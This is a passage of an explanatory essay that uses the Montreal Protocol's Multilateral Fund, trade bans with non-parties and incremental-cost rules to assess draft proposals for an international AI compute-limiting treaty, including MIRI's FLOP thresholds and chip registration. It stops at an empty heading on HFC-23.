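# Paying Countries to Join and Stopping Smugglers: What the Ozone Treaty Suggests for a Global AI Compute Agreement

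## The ozone treaty and what a compute agreement would control

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is the 1987 treaty under which the world's governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals behind the thinning of the ozone layer. Every country has joined it. Getting them all to join required money, which richer members have paid to poorer ones through a Multilateral Fund since the early 1990s. Enforcing the rules required a long campaign against a black market in the banned chemicals. Several groups of researchers now propose a compute agreement, a treaty that would limit the computing power that companies and governments use to develop advanced AI. No such treaty exists, but there are detailed drafts of one.

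### CFCs and the rules of 1987

Industrial chemists developed CFCs as refrigerants around 1930. The gases do not burn, hardly react with anything and are not very toxic, so manufacturers also began using them in aerosol cans and to blow foam. But because they are so stable, almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where most of the world's ozone sits. Strong ultraviolet light there splits a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule. The chlorine removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on in a second reaction, and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it is bound up in another compound. Bromine, which comes from the halons in fire extinguishers, works the same way and destroys more ozone per atom.

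Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme, lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the risks. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

The first version was modest. Industrial countries undertook to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got a delay. "Consumption" has a special meaning in the treaty:

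consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 10,000 tonnes of a chemical, imports 2,000 and exports 5,000 has a consumption of 7,000 tonnes under the treaty, regardless of how much its households and repair shops use. Officials therefore need honest reporting from a small number of factories and from customs, and don't have to track the CFCs in millions of refrigerators. Members also weight each tonne by how much ozone it can destroy relative to CFC-11, which has a weight of 1. Halon-1301 has a weight of 10, and the refrigerant HCFC-22 has a weight of 0.055.

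The formula has weak points. If the exporting country subtracts a shipment and smugglers bring it into another country unrecorded, those tonnes drop out of the world's total. The definition of production also leaves out recycled chemicals and feedstock, meaning chemicals that a factory turns entirely into something else.

Governments tightened the rules repeatedly. They can *amend* the treaty to add new chemicals, which each country must then ratify, or *adjust* it to speed up the timetable for chemicals already on the list, which binds all members without ratification. They have amended it five times and adjusted it six times. In 1990 they turned the 50% cut in CFCs into a full phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996 for industrial countries, while developing countries had until 2010. The list grew from eight chemicals to nearly a hundred. It came to include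 the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that had replaced CFCs and then, under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that had replaced HCFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the chemicals already in the air last a long time. UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) sponsor a scientific assessment every four years, and the latest complete one dates from 2022. It found that if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full report is due at the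 end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

The ozone hole in any single year is poor evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributes this year's greater loss to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

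Feedstock is a more serious worry. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) recounts that negotiators exempted it because they assumed only about 0.5% would leak. Those emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock and space debris could together delay it by up to a decade. A small exemption can grow into a significant leak even in a successful treaty, and the same could happen with exemptions in an AI agreement.

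### Why computing power

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, a computer runs text through it, measures how badly the model predicted the next fragment, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP, and the total for a training run is its training compute. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per fragment, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on two trillion fragments takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

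Ordinary processors are far too slow for this. AI chips do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The usual yardstick is the H100, from the American company Nvidia, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. Even at that speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to complete 10^24 FLOP. Developers therefore split the job across thousands of chips, connected by very fast links because they must constantly exchange results. The equipment is expensive, fills a building and uses a lot of electricity.

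That physical bulk is why so many proposals start with compute. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, gives three reasons. Outsiders can detect compute because large training runs need buildings and power. Governments can exclude people from it by controlling who buys chips, and they can measure it in FLOP. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, since anyone can copy a file. Few companies supply the chips, which also makes compute easier to control. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns.

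Some laws already use the same measure. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. In both cases the government took the developer's word for the number. Ansari found that none of the jurisdictions he surveyed had an independent technical way to check it. That is tolerable for a domestic reporting rule, but a treaty between rivals would probably fail without such a check.

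Compute is also an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what people worry about. A kilogram of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year because researchers keep finding better training methods. On one widely used estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now would take little more than 10^22 in four years, and a fixed compute limit would allow increasingly capable models.

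### A draft agreement from 2025

The most fully worked-out draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI much smarter than humans would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the agreement article by article, with commentary and precedents. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while people go on using today's AI. The draft is useful even to readers who don't share MIRI's forecast, because it contains specific numbers, and readers can consider who would accept each one and who would cheat.

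The rules on training depend on the size of the run.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report; US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing; only methods from an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
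| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10^24. People could keep running those models, but nobody could train a new one with as much compute. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the current frontier to leave a margin in case algorithms improve, and they describe their thresholds as best guesses that need more study.

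Enforcing a limit on training depends on knowing where the chips are. The draft therefore requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity to be in a facility that the government has declared to the agreement's technical body. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, whatever chips supply it, much as the ozone treaty converts different gases into a common unit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to hardly any private individuals. Two standard eight-chip servers are within the threshold, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it. A cluster split between buildings still counts as one if fast links join the parts or if they work together on the same job.

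The figure of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the real times would be longer. Someone with a small hidden cluster could in theory break the ban, but it would take years, while a few thousand smuggled chips could do it in days. The draft therefore depends heavily on keeping large numbers of chips from going missing.

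Governments would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find all the larger clusters on their territory, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction, because smugglers could otherwise label working chips as scrap. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards to prevent their diversion from the monitored stock.

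The United States and China would run the agreement as the initial members of its Executive Council, which could admit others, would decide by consensus and would pay the regular budget. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. That body's director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is an awkward case because Beijing claims it as part of China. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear material. Countries that stay outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips.

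The draft's most contentious part is its restriction on research. The authors admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is unavoidable here because better algorithms would otherwise shrink the dangerous cluster each year until it fitted in an ordinary home. The ozone negotiators, by contrast, wanted chemists to keep inventing, because every good substitute for a CFC made the treaty cheaper to obey.

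The Montreal Protocol began with a partial cut and grew stricter as members gained confidence in it, whereas the full MIRI treaty text would stop the leading AI companies' main activity within months. MIRI also sketches a slower route that begins with transparency measures. That seems a more plausible way to start, though it gives up some of the speed that MIRI thinks necessary.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes another design, a "Compute Pause Button" that would build FLOP limits into chips and add a global chip registry, production quotas and export controls. Haydn Belfield, a British researcher, has proposed four linked institutions, including a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an international AI agency modeled on the nuclear inspectorate. From here on, the MIRI draft is the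 main example because its numbers are the easiest to test.

### The politics in December 2026

No compute agreement exists, and no government has formally proposed one. The closest thing to a negotiation is between the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). The stated purpose of the dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), which is far short of limiting anything. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that the dialogue has begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Later in November,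 in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In September, Trump had told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, in the same week that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). Britain wants to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

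If talks ever reach the point of limiting compute, the two leading powers could write most of the rules, but they could not make them work alone, because chips can be moved across borders and data centres can be built wherever there is power and money. The ozone treaty's members faced both difficulties with CFCs and left a long record of what they tried and what it cost. That record may help show whether payments can bring countries in and whether smuggling can be held down.

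## Why developing countries joined the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989 without China and India, the world's two most populous countries. The members that met in London in June 1990 accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But a hundred members of the United Nations had still not joined. Mostafa Tolba, who headed UNEP, told the delegates that two of the missing countries held more than a third of humanity and that there could be "no meaningful Protocol" without incentives for them.

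### Why China and India stayed out

China and India opposed the 1987 treaty outright. Most poor countries made no CFCs and used few, but these two had their own factories and fast-growing demand for refrigerators and other goods that relied on the chemicals. According to *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund* (Tieszen, 2010), a master's report that draws on earlier scholarship, they argued that the industrial countries had done most of the damage and that they themselves had poverty and disease to deal with first. A former official in India's environment ministry thought it grossly unfair to expect poor countries to "adopt policies and spend money to solve problems created by other countries".

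Substitutes would also cost more than CFCs, though nobody knew how much more. Consultants presented a first estimate for India at a negotiating session in Geneva in March 1990. The report of that session, issued together with Schmidt's *Study on the role that new or existing institutions might play* (1990), puts the extra cost to the Indian economy at $1.2 billion up to 2010, in 1990 dollars and discounted at 8% a year. If Indians could keep topping up existing equipment with CFCs, the cost fell to $120 million, plus about $140 million a year after 2010. The higher estimate also assumed that the substitutes would use much more energy, which some at the meeting doubted, and it left out savings from recycling. Because the two estimates differed tenfold, India could not know how much joining the treaty would cost, and it had good reason to ask others to carry the risk.

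### Ten more years

The 1987 treaty already contained one concession. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kg of CFCs and halons per person could wait ten years before applying the controls. Countries that qualify are called Article 5 countries, after the article that sets out their rights.

The limit was generous to large, poor countries. China had about 1.1 billion people in 1990, so its ceiling was roughly 340,000 tonnes a year. India's was around 255,000 tonnes. Tieszen's figures show that the Multilateral Fund later approved money to phase out about 113,000 tonnes of consumption in China and under 26,000 tonnes in India. A few richer developing countries, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, exceeded the limit. They had no grace period, and the members later put them on the list of donors.

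Governments still complained. At the London meeting, one developing country's delegate said that officials had turned investors away because of the CFC quota, and objected that poor countries had to hold their consumption 70% below that of rich ones. The London amendment then changed the baseline for Article 5 countries' cuts to their average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. That gave them room to increase their CFC use first, and even a reason to, since higher use in those three years would raise a country's baseline.

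The ten-year delay made the treaty cheaper for developing countries, but not free, and it postponed the hardest decision, which was whether to make the cuts. *Who will win the ozone game*, a paper that applies game theory to the protocol, calls the ten-year period a cause of instability. A government could enjoy the benefits of membership for a decade and leave when the cuts fell due. The grace period also maintained a legal supply of CFCs after rich countries had stopped production, which smugglers later exploited.

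### The trade ban with non-parties

Article 4 made staying out more expensive. It forbids members to trade controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and it allows them to extend the ban to goods. For the original CFCs and halons, the version that governments adopted in London set these dates:

| Date | What members had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties |
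| 1 January 1992 | Draw up a list of products that contain the chemicals, then ban imports of those products from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect |
| 1 January 1993 | Ban exports of the chemicals to non-parties |
| 1 January 1994 | Decide whether to restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them |

How much this hurt a country depended on whether it made its own CFCs. A country that imported all its CFCs would lose its suppliers. A country with its own CFC plants could keep its refrigerators running, but its chemical companies would lose foreign customers, and its manufacturers could no longer sell refrigerators containing CFCs to members. The last item in the table could have restricted much more trade, because electronics factories cleaned their products with CFC solvents.

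The penalty for staying out also grew as more countries joined. An outsider could still trade with other outsiders, but each new member shrank that market. This approach suited CFCs because few companies made them. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) puts the number of manufacturers at only 15.

Some governments wanted to ban the export of CFC technology to non-parties, a proposal listed in UNEP's *Remaining Issues to Be Addressed at the Fourth Meeting* (1990). Under the 1987 text, members only had to "discourage" such exports, and this milder wording survived. China and India could therefore have stayed outside the treaty with the plants they already had, and perhaps bought equipment for more.

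### The London bargain of 1990

The developing countries wanted money on top of existing aid. At the March session in Geneva every delegation accepted that principle, known as additionality, but they disagreed about who should pay and who should control the fund. China, Finland, the Netherlands and the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, proposed compulsory contributions in proportion to each rich country's use of the chemicals in 1986. Britain preferred the ordinary United Nations scale, which roughly follows national income, and wanted the World Bank to administer the money as a "safety net" for costs that other aid did not cover.

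In May the consensus that donors should provide additional money broke down. UNEP's *Report of the Second Session of the Third Meeting* (1990) records that one delegation wanted the World Bank to finance help for developing countries from its existing resources, with donors adding money only if they chose to. The developing countries expressed "deep dismay". The World Bank's representative replied that the Bank could take responsibility for the programme only with additional funding. The report does not name the delegation, but historians generally identify it as the United States, which dropped its objection shortly before the London conference.

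Washington's underlying worry was probably climate change. If rich countries paid poor ones to give up CFCs, poor countries could ask for the same for giving up fossil fuels, at far greater expense. In London the representative of "a major potential contributor", almost certainly the United States, agreed to the fund on condition that it created no new bureaucracy and set no precedent. Both the amended treaty and UNEP's *Decision II/8*, which set up an interim fund, meet the second condition by stating that the arrangement is "without prejudice" to whatever governments might agree on other environmental issues.

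The members created the interim fund by a separate decision, so it could open on 1 January 1991 without waiting for countries to ratify the London Amendment. The amendment did not enter into force until 10 August 1992, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

The treaty's parties gave the fund $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties". The clause doesn't name China or India. Margaret Thatcher, who opened the conference, was hardly more explicit when she said Britain would give at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Tieszen reports, citing an earlier study, that China and India would ratify only if the fund was increased to $240 million.

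The sum had some basis in earlier figures. In March, delegates had estimated that setting up the fund and paying for country studies and training would cost $18–20 million, the first projects in existing member countries $120 million, and projects in countries likely to join soon $100–120 million, for a total of $238–260 million. Contributions followed the UN scale, with a ceiling of 25% for any one country, which was the method Britain had wanted. The United States would pay a quarter of the budget, or about $13.3 million a year at the lower level, and Japan about $7.1 million.

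The fund's $240 million over three years was little compared with the $1.2 billion that consultants had estimated for India alone up to 2010. But the amended treaty promised that the fund would meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying that its governing body accepted, and rich countries would refill it as needed.

Developing countries also wanted protection in case the money did not arrive. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), a set of proposals from Tolba, would have made their obligation to comply "subject to" financial assistance and the transfer of technology. Donors could read that as permission to stop complying whenever a payment was late. The softer final wording acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of both promises, and it adds a procedure.

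An Article 5 country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply, because the money or technology is inadequate, may notify the secretariat. The members must consider the case at their next meeting and decide what to do. Until then, they may not start non-compliance proceedings against that country, but it remains bound by the treaty.

The promise to transfer technology remained the weaker one. Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the conference, told Parliament a few days later that governments could not simply guarantee technology transfer because they did not own the technology. Private companies held the patents and know-how. But Patten also reported that the Indian and Chinese delegations would both recommend joining (Hansard, 1990). The Indian delegate said in London that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text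 met many of their concerns.

### Seven votes each

In May the draft plan for the fund's Executive Committee still had no voting rule. It provided only for seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest. The London conference kept the seven-plus-seven structure and told the committee to decide by consensus whenever possible. If consensus fails, a proposal has to pass two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the members present and voting support it;
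- a majority of each group supports it.

When all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes to reach two-thirds, and these must include at least four of the seven donor countries and four of the seven recipients. A proposal backed by all seven donors and three recipients fails despite having ten votes, as does one backed by all seven recipients and three donors. A proposal with six votes from one group and four from the other passes. Any four members of either group can therefore block a decision.

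The donors made a major concession by giving developing countries equal voting power in the ozone fund. At the World Bank, votes largely follow financial contributions. On the ozone fund's first committee, the United States, which paid a quarter of the budget, had one vote, as did Ghana. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* (1999), an article on how the fund developed, calls the equal voting powers "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries. The World Bank got a large role in running investment projects, but under the committee's authority.

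The London Amendment extended the same principle to the treaty as a whole. Under the 1987 rules, a vote to tighten the timetable needed a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the big industrial users. The amendment replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed members. If China and India joined, rich countries could no longer bring deadlines forward against the wishes of most developing members.

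### When joining pays

The grace period, the trade ban and the fund all affect the same decision, and a simple formula shows how. A government that cares only about its own country's gains and losses will join if

B_in − C + P ≥ B_out − T

B_in is the benefit the country gets from the ozone layer if it joins, and C is its cost of complying. P is the payment it receives. B_out is the benefit it gets if it stays out, and T is the trade it then loses. B_out is usually not much smaller than B_in, because an outsider enjoys the ozone that other countries' cuts protect. That is the temptation to free-ride. The smallest payment that will bring the country in is

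P = C − T − (B_in − B_out)

A hypothetical country would receive benefits worth $500 million if it joined the treaty and $450 million if it stayed out. Complying would cost it $1,000 million today. If it could wait ten years to pay, the present value of that cost would fall to $463 million at the 8% annual discount rate that India's consultants used. For simplicity, this example assumes that the delay doesn't change the benefits.

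| Situation | Compliance cost ($ million) | Trade losses outside ($ million) | Smallest sufficient payment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grace period, no trade ban | 1,000 | 0 | 950 |
| Grace period only | 463 | 0 | 413 |
| Grace period and moderate trade ban | 463 | 150 | 263 |
| Grace period and severe trade ban | 463 | 450 | None |

In the third row, joining without a payment would leave the country with 500 − 463 = $37 million, and staying out would leave it with 450 − 150 = $300 million. The payment has to cover the $263 million difference. In the last row, the country joins without a payment.

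Governments discount a promise of money when they doubt that donors will pay. If this government thinks there is only a 60% chance of payment, an offer of $263 million is worth $158 million to it, and donors would have to offer about $438 million to bring it in. The London clause on compliance and the recipients' votes on the committee reduced this problem somewhat by giving recipients more confidence in the offer, at no extra cost to the donors.

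The formula also shows why governments argue about cost estimates. The higher figure for India made a large payment look necessary, but if the lower one was right, a moderate trade ban might have been enough by itself. Each country knows the most about its own costs and gains from overstating them.

### Was it the money or the trade threat?

China acceded in June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. India Environment Portal's *CFC phaseout timing sparks North South row* dates India's signature to May 1992.

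What the two governments said and did suggests that the fund persuaded them to join. They refused in 1987, even though the treaty already had a grace period and a trade ban, and changed their position when money was offered. Chinese ministries agreed among themselves not to sign until the treaty provided financial and technical aid. Tieszen cites a 2003 study in which Zhao and Ortolano call the fund China's "dominant incentive", though China had other reasons to join. By July 2009, China had received $851 million, a third of everything the fund had paid out.

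Negotiators have an obvious reason to say that only money will persuade their countries to join, so their statements are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, the economist Scott Barrett (2009) attributes the protocol's success partly to "credible sanctions" and well-designed enforcement. If a trade threat works, countries join before anyone has to carry it out, so it leaves few signs of its effect.

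The dates also fit that explanation. China and India both joined before 1 January 1993, when the ban on exports to non-parties was due to start. Restrictions on products were expected around the same time. Both countries had exports to protect. Membership let Chinese manufacturers go on selling goods containing CFCs to other members, and India sold refrigerant gases to other developing countries. The Stimson Center's study calls the trade restrictions "a significant incentive", but it also credits the fund with attracting countries like China.

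*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) used the dates on which countries ratified the protocol to estimate whether each government's decision sped up or slowed down the others'. A trade ban should speed them up, because every new member makes staying out more costly. But countries can also join in a cluster for other reasons, such as alarm about the ozone hole or the hope of a share in the fund, so clustering alone would not show that the trade ban caused them to join.

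The list of contributions to the new fund in the London documents includes 23 developing countries with nothing to pay, among them Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and Zambia. All had joined the treaty before the fund existed. Some may have expected it. Brazil and Chile were still outside the treaty in March 1990 but had joined by May, when a fund already looked likely. Still, many poor countries joined with only the grace period, the trade rules and perhaps a hope of aid to persuade them.

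China and India stood apart mainly because of their factories. Of the 25 countries that later received the most from the fund, only seven had any approved cuts in production, and China and India accounted for 89% of that tonnage. Most of the others relied heavily on imports, so a ban on exports to non-parties threatened their supply directly, whereas China and India could supply themselves. In the formula, T was large relative to C for a typical importer but small for China and India, and the fund had to make up the difference. The fund was probably decisive for those two countries, while the trade ban mattered more elsewhere and reduced the payment needed to bring China and India in.

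The money may also have made the threat easier to defend. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. The same objection would have applied in 1990 if rich countries that had caused most of the damage had cut off trade with India for refusing to pay to repair it. The objection was much weaker once those countries had offered to cover the extra costs.

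Some people thought the developing countries had settled for too little. Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, won concessions on finance and technology, but critics at home said she should have used developing countries' bargaining power to get more. *Who will win the ozone game* makes a similar criticism of developing countries in general.

The fund's first years gave the critics some support. *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* (India Environment Portal) reports that France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind with their contributions by the end of 1992. India had expected about $2 billion in total but had received just over $10 million by mid-1995, according to *The phase continues* (Down To Earth, 1995). It still stayed in the treaty. Leaving would have meant losing the chance of larger payments and facing the trade ban. The ban may have mattered more for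 keeping India in than for persuading it to join.

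## How the Multilateral Fund decides what to pay

The London conference promised developing countries "all agreed incremental costs", and the Multilateral Fund has spent more than three decades deciding which costs that covers. A factory owner who applies for a grant would like the best machinery on the market, while donors want to pay only for eliminating the chemical. The Fund's Executive Committee, on which developing countries and donors have equal votes, has therefore written detailed rules on who qualifies, which costs count and how much it will pay per kilogram of the chemical eliminated.

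### What counts as an incremental cost

The Fund compares a factory's costs after the switch with what it would have spent by carrying on as before:

incremental cost = capital cost + extra operating cost − savings

Capital cost covers new or altered equipment, safety systems, trial runs and training. Operating cost covers items such as a more expensive refrigerant or compressor, and the Fund pays it only for a limited period after the switch. If the new process saves money, the Fund subtracts the saving.

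In 1992 the parties agreed on a list of costs the Fund can pay. The first principle in the Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* is that a project should use the most cost-effective and efficient option, taking into account the country's industrial strategy. Reviewers should also consider whether a plant could make something else, so that the country does not lose its industry or export income. IGSD (2014), an environmental law nonprofit in Washington, notes that the Fund can also pay for patents and royalties. This partly addressed the complaint that companies in rich countries owned the substitutes. The Fund can also pay to collect and recycle old chemicals, and to destroy them where that is cost-effective, according to the list UNEP publishes with the committee's terms of reference.

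### A refrigerator factory applies

An application starts in the government's ozone unit, a small office that the Fund usually helps pay for. One of the Fund's agencies, such as the World Bank or UNIDO (the United Nations Industrial Development Organization), sends engineers to the factory and writes the proposal. The Fund's secretariat in Montreal then reviews the costs line by line and argues with the agency about them before the Executive Committee decides.

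A hypothetical refrigerator factory shows how the rules worked in the late 1990s. It makes 60,000 refrigerators a year and uses 50 tonnes of CFCs, 40 to blow the insulating foam in their walls and 10 as refrigerant. Local investors own 70% of the company and a European firm owns the rest. The factory sells 8% of its output in industrial countries. Its costs are invented, but the rules and the ceiling are the Fund's actual ones.

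The reviewers first check the baseline, which is the factory's CFC use in the year before the project was prepared or its average over the previous three years. They ignore any growth the owners were planning. They also check when the owners installed the equipment, because the Fund doesn't pay to convert newer lines. This factory bought its machines in 1989, so all 50 tonnes qualify.

The company asks for $800,000. It wants to blow its foam with cyclopentane, which does not harm ozone but burns easily, so the factory needs new foaming machines, gas detectors and ventilation. The proposed machines could handle many more refrigerators than the old ones, so the reviewers cut $150,000 for the added capacity, which the company would have to pay for itself if it wanted it. That leaves $560,000 in capital costs.

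The remaining $90,000 is for operating costs. Each refrigerator will cost $3 more to make, which adds up to $180,000 a year, and the Fund normally covered about six months of such costs for household refrigerators. The owners would probably prefer several years, but after the switch they can raise their prices or find cheaper suppliers.

The next step is to check the project against a cost ceiling. In 1995 the committee set a maximum cost per kilogram of CFC eliminated, weighted by ozone damage, for each type of use. It was $13.76 for household refrigerators, $7.83 for rigid foam and $4.40 for aerosols. These ceilings steered money towards the cheapest cuts and gave reviewers a standard for rejecting expensive designs. The factory's project would exceed the refrigerator ceiling at $800,000, or $16 per kilogram, but passes at $650,000, or $13 per kilogram.

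The Fund then deducts the European firm's 30% share. The donors saw no reason to subsidise companies from industrial countries, because those companies could pay for their own conversions and probably had the technology already. The Fund therefore paid nothing to factories wholly owned by such companies.

Exports to industrial countries could also reduce the grant, since customers there would otherwise get CFC-free goods at the donors' expense. The Fund ignored these exports if they were up to 10% of output, reduced the grant for higher shares and paid nothing above 70%. This factory exports 8%, so its exports don't reduce its grant.

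| Step | Amount ($) |
|---|---|
| Company's request | 800,000 |
| Extra production capacity | −150,000 |
| Agreed incremental cost | 650,000 |
| Foreign share, 30% | −195,000 |
| Exports to industrial countries, 8% | 0 |
| Grant | 455,000 |

The Fund pays $9.10 for each kilogram of annual CFC use that the factory gives up. The owners must pay the other $345,000 if they want the whole project, including the larger machines. The Fund's money goes to the agency, which buys and installs the equipment. The factory must scrap or disable its old CFC machines so that nobody can sell them for use elsewhere.

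The Fund's advisers use rougher figures when budgeting for hundreds of factories. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the group of outside experts that estimates what the Fund will need, deducts 15% from manufacturing costs to allow for foreign ownership. In July 2026 the panel defended this as a "reasonable legacy assumption", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). For an individual factory, the deduction is the share that foreign owners actually hold.

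### The cut-off date

If the Fund had paid to convert any CFC line, regardless of its age, companies would have had a reason to build more of them. Suppose that in 1996 a manufacturer could buy a CFC line for $1 million or a CFC-free one for $1.3 million, and that converting the CFC line later would cost $500,000. If the company expected the Fund to pay for the conversion, the CFC line would be the better buy, because the company would end up with CFC-free equipment for $1 million. Donors would then pay $500,000 to convert a line that their own promise had encouraged the company to buy.

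In July 1995 the Executive Committee decided not to pay for converting any capacity installed after 25 July of that year. The manufacturer would then pay $1.5 million in total if it started with CFCs, so it would save $200,000 by choosing the CFC-free line at once. The rule costs almost nothing to run because inspectors need only the date the equipment was installed. An owner can try to falsify an invoice, but a date is still much easier to establish than what a company would have built without the Fund.

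The date fell in the same week as the decision, so companies had no time to add new production lines before it. For later chemicals, the date and the decision were further apart.

| Chemicals | Cut-off date | When governments set it |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 25 July 1995 | July 1995 |
| HCFCs | 21 September 2007 | April 2010 |
| HFCs, most developing countries | 1 January 2020 | October 2016 |
| HFCs, ten countries on a later schedule | 1 January 2024 | October 2016 |

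The committee set the HCFC date retroactively, at the day the parties sped up the phase-out of those chemicals. But it didn't agree on that date until 2010, and companies that invested in the meantime didn't know whether they would qualify. The HFC dates had the opposite problem because governments announced them more than three years ahead, and more than seven years ahead for India, Saudi Arabia and the rest of the later group. Manufacturers in those countries could go on installing HFC equipment and still ask for help replacing it.

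In the 1990s the Fund paid some factories to switch from CFCs to HCFCs, the best substitute then available for many uses. When the parties later tightened the rules on HCFCs, some of those factories asked for money to convert again, and the committee agreed to pay in certain cases. A cut-off date keeps donors from paying to convert capacity built after it, but they may still have to pay twice if governments ban a substitute the Fund has already paid for.

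### Paying far above cost: HFC-23

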